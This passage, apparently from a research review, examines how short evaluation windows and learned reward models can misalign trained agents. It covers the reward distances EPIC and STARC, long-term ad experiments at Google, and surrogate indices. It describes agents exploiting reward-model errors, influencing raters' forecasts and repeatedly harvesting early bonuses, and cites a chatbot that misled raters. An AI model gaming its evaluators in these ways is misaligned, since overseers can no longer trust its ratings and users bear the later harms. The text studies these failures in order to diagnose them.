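The reward may also be wrong at every horizon, as with the faulty sensor. As a control, the designer can train with the same reward and a longer horizon. If the intended return doesn't improve, the short horizon probably wasn't the cause. But the agent could also have failed to learn with the longer horizon, so the designer should apply the first test there too.

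When the reward comes from a learned model, strong optimization can exploit the model's errors. The designer can check for this by asking the same kind of rater to judge the trained agent's behavior within the original window. Low ratings despite high model scores suggest a problem with the reward model. If the raters approve of behavior that later turns out badly, the problem is probably the window. Liang and colleagues' human participants fit this second pattern, since before the outcome they rated the misleading chatbot about as highly as the other one.

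The remaining possible explanation for a changed rating is that raters are inconsistent. Asking for a second rating before any consequences have appeared shows how much ratings vary on their own. Random errors average out as the number of ratings grows, but a consistent shift after the outcome remains. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no such control in their browser-extension study of chat ratings, because they asked for second ratings only after a possibly related event. Participants said they changed their ratings because they had checked facts or reconsidered their options. Having a group rate chats again without a related event would help test that explanation.

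### Comparing rewards without training an agent

Judging a reward by training an agent on it takes a lot of computation and can mislead. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward looks bad if the learning algorithm fails. A bad reward can also look good. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B, the agent still correctly goes to A, and the error appears only when A is no longer available.

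Comparing two reward functions directly requires ignoring differences that don't matter, such as those from doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that shaping, besides leaving the optimal policies unchanged, preserves comparisons between complete trajectories if all starting states have the same potential.

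Shaping does change comparisons between short clips. For example, two clips might start in the same state, last two steps and earn no reward before shaping, but end in states with potentials of 1 and 0. At γ = 0.9, shaping gives the first clip 0.81 more reward than the second. Under the formula for clip comparisons, a rater who judged by the shaped reward would choose the first clip 69% of the time, instead of 50% without shaping. Two rewards that rank every policy the same way can therefore imply different ratings after a short evaluation window.

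Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. Any potential added to the reward cancels out of this expression. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. A small distance guarantees that an agent optimizing one reward loses little by the other, as long as the chosen transitions cover those that the best policies would make.

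Because EPIC pairs states at random, it includes transitions that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these transitions because its training data contained nothing similar. Gleave and colleagues included them on purpose because they might become possible in a new environment.

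Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the environment's real transitions instead. One version replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the value of a state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This is the advantage of the action under that policy. After rescaling, the distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. In tests on small random problems with 49,152 pairs of rewards, this distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the return an agent lost by optimizing the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were less reliable for a simulated robot arm. The method put two equivalent rewards 0.90 apart when the true distance was 0, though it still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

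Neither distance detects a horizon that is too short, because both are calculated on the assumption that an agent optimizes the two rewards over the whole future with the same γ. In the choice between 1 and 10, the agent trains on the reward the designer wants, so the distance is 0, yet the policy that is best at γ = 0.8 earns 9 less than it could.

Rewards at STARC distance 0 may no longer be at distance 0 if the discount factor changes. Suppose a state halfway along a route has a potential of 1,000 and all other states have a potential of 0. At γ = 0.99, shaping adds 990 on entering that state and subtracts 1,000 on leaving it a step later. The deduction is worth 990 after discounting, so the two cancel. An agent with γ = 0.95 values the deduction at 950, so it gets a net bonus of 40 for taking that route. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*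 (2024) proves that rewards no observer could distinguish by watching behavior at one γ can be as far apart as STARC allows at another.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive a related result about inferring a person's goals from behavior. If the assumed γ is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be nearly unrelated to the true one. Both are worst-case results that depend on large potentials. With a potential of 1 instead of 1,000, the bonus in the example would be 0.04.

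The distances are still useful as a control. If the distance is small at the designer's own γ, the misalignment probably comes from the horizon or failed learning rather than a wrong reward. But calculating the distance requires the true reward, which designers rarely know outside benchmarks.

### Users who learn to ignore ads

Companies that run websites can observe late outcomes directly, and their intended return is usually revenue or the number of returning users. Most rely on A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups, but a two-week test has a short evaluation window.

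Google's search ads are a well-documented case. Showing more ads raises clicks at once, but users who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. If a change raises clicks by 10% at first and users then become 15% less likely to click, the company ends up with 6.5% fewer clicks than before. A company relying on a short test would still adopt the change, because the test would measure only the initial gain.

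In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated what users had learned from the immediate effect of the ads. After several months, they showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. Simply running the test for longer had not worked, because seasons and other product updates changed the immediate effect by more than the learning they wanted to measure.

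That method gives no result until the test is over. To follow the change as it happened, the team also gave the new version to a fresh random sample of browsers each day and compared them with browsers that had received it all along. Both groups saw the same version that day and differed only in their past exposure.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level. The main cause was the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. Google then cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years. They report that this was good for both users and the business.

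### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Few companies can wait months for every decision. Athey, Chetty and colleagues proposed combining several early measurements into a surrogate index, which predicts the late outcome. An analyst fits the index to past users whose late outcomes are known, applies it to users in a new experiment, and compares the average predictions for the treatment and control groups. Suppose 80% of past subscribers who visited on five days in their first week were still subscribed a year later, compared with 50% of those who visited on two days. If a new design moves a tenth of users from two days to five, the index predicts that one-year retention will rise by 3 percentage points.

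*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind such a prediction:

- The experiment assigns users to versions at random, at least among users with the same background.
- Once the early measurements and the user's background are known, the version itself gives no further information about the late outcome.
- Early measurements predict late outcomes in the same way in the past data and in the experiment.

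The second assumption is the most relevant to short horizons. If the new design gets its extra visits by sending alarming notifications, users may visit on five days and still cancel. The index would count these visits the same as any others.

Hidden traits can also break the assumption. For example, people with a lot of free time visit more often and stay subscribed longer, so past data exaggerates how much an extra visit increases retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change can then raise early engagement overall while lowering long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

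An index can still beat a single early number. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predicted revenue with actual revenue after an 18-month wait. With more than a month of data, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing treatments directly by one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice. This is fairly direct evidence that relying on an early proxy can miss improvements that a forecast of the late outcome would find.

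### How often early and late results disagree

The broadest recent evidence suggests that early results usually show the correct direction of an effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest forecast, a measure's early value.

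The exceptions resemble the problems with chat ratings, in that low-quality content gained attention at first but lost it later. Facebook turned off several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

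Sigerson and colleagues caution that systematic public evidence is scarce. When a test's results are obviously bad, companies usually end it early, so they rarely learn how the results would have developed. Even a two-month test may be too short, since in a test of ad load at the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

The 95% figure also comes from ordinary product changes, which are a weaker test than training against the early score. Suppose 95 of 100 possible changes have lasting gains and five have gains that later reverse. A company that picks one at random chooses badly 5% of the time. But if those five also have the largest early gains, a system that picks the highest early score will always choose one of them. One workshop participant described a similar risk with surrogates, in which a team could notice that activity on day 7 predicts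 activity on day 60 and start sending notifications every seven days. This would raise activity on day 7 but not on day 60.

There is much less evidence from real use of AI assistants. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people readily took personal advice from assistants but their well-being didn't improve. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Both studies suggest that early benefits can poorly predict later ones. Neither study compares assistants trained with different horizons, so the harm could have other causes, such as using any assistant at all.

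### Conditions under which a short horizon should do harm

The theory and experiments suggest that four conditions make harm from a short horizon more likely. A designer can test each one by changing it and keeping the rest of the training the same.

First, important consequences arrive after the window closes, and they depend on what the agent did. Lefebvre and Durand take from earlier work a bound on the loss from a low γ. This bound shrinks to zero as the agent's actions stop affecting what happens next. Extending the window should therefore help an assistant that recommends televisions more than one that solves arithmetic problems, because a rater can check an arithmetic answer at once.

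The second condition is that the agent can influence the evaluator's forecast. To test this, the designer keeps the early rating but has the evaluator predict the outcome from information the agent can't affect, such as the manufacturer's specifications. If late outcomes improve as much as they do with a longer window, the agent was probably gaining by influencing the forecast.

Third, the agent can collect an early bonus repeatedly. This requires both a short evaluation window and a long optimization horizon, because returning for the bonus is worthwhile only if training adds up the bonuses. Giving each bonus only once should prevent this. A low enough γ should too, although it may also remove the incentive to finish the task.

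Finally, harm should grow with the strength of optimization. A designer can test this without training by generating n answers to each request and selecting the one with the best early rating, then repeating the selection with ratings given after the outcome. With n = 1, both methods select the same answer. If the short window is harmful, the later outcomes of the two selections should differ more as n rises to 4, 16 and 64. If they remain similar even at n = 64, the early ratings are probably safe to use up to that level of optimization.
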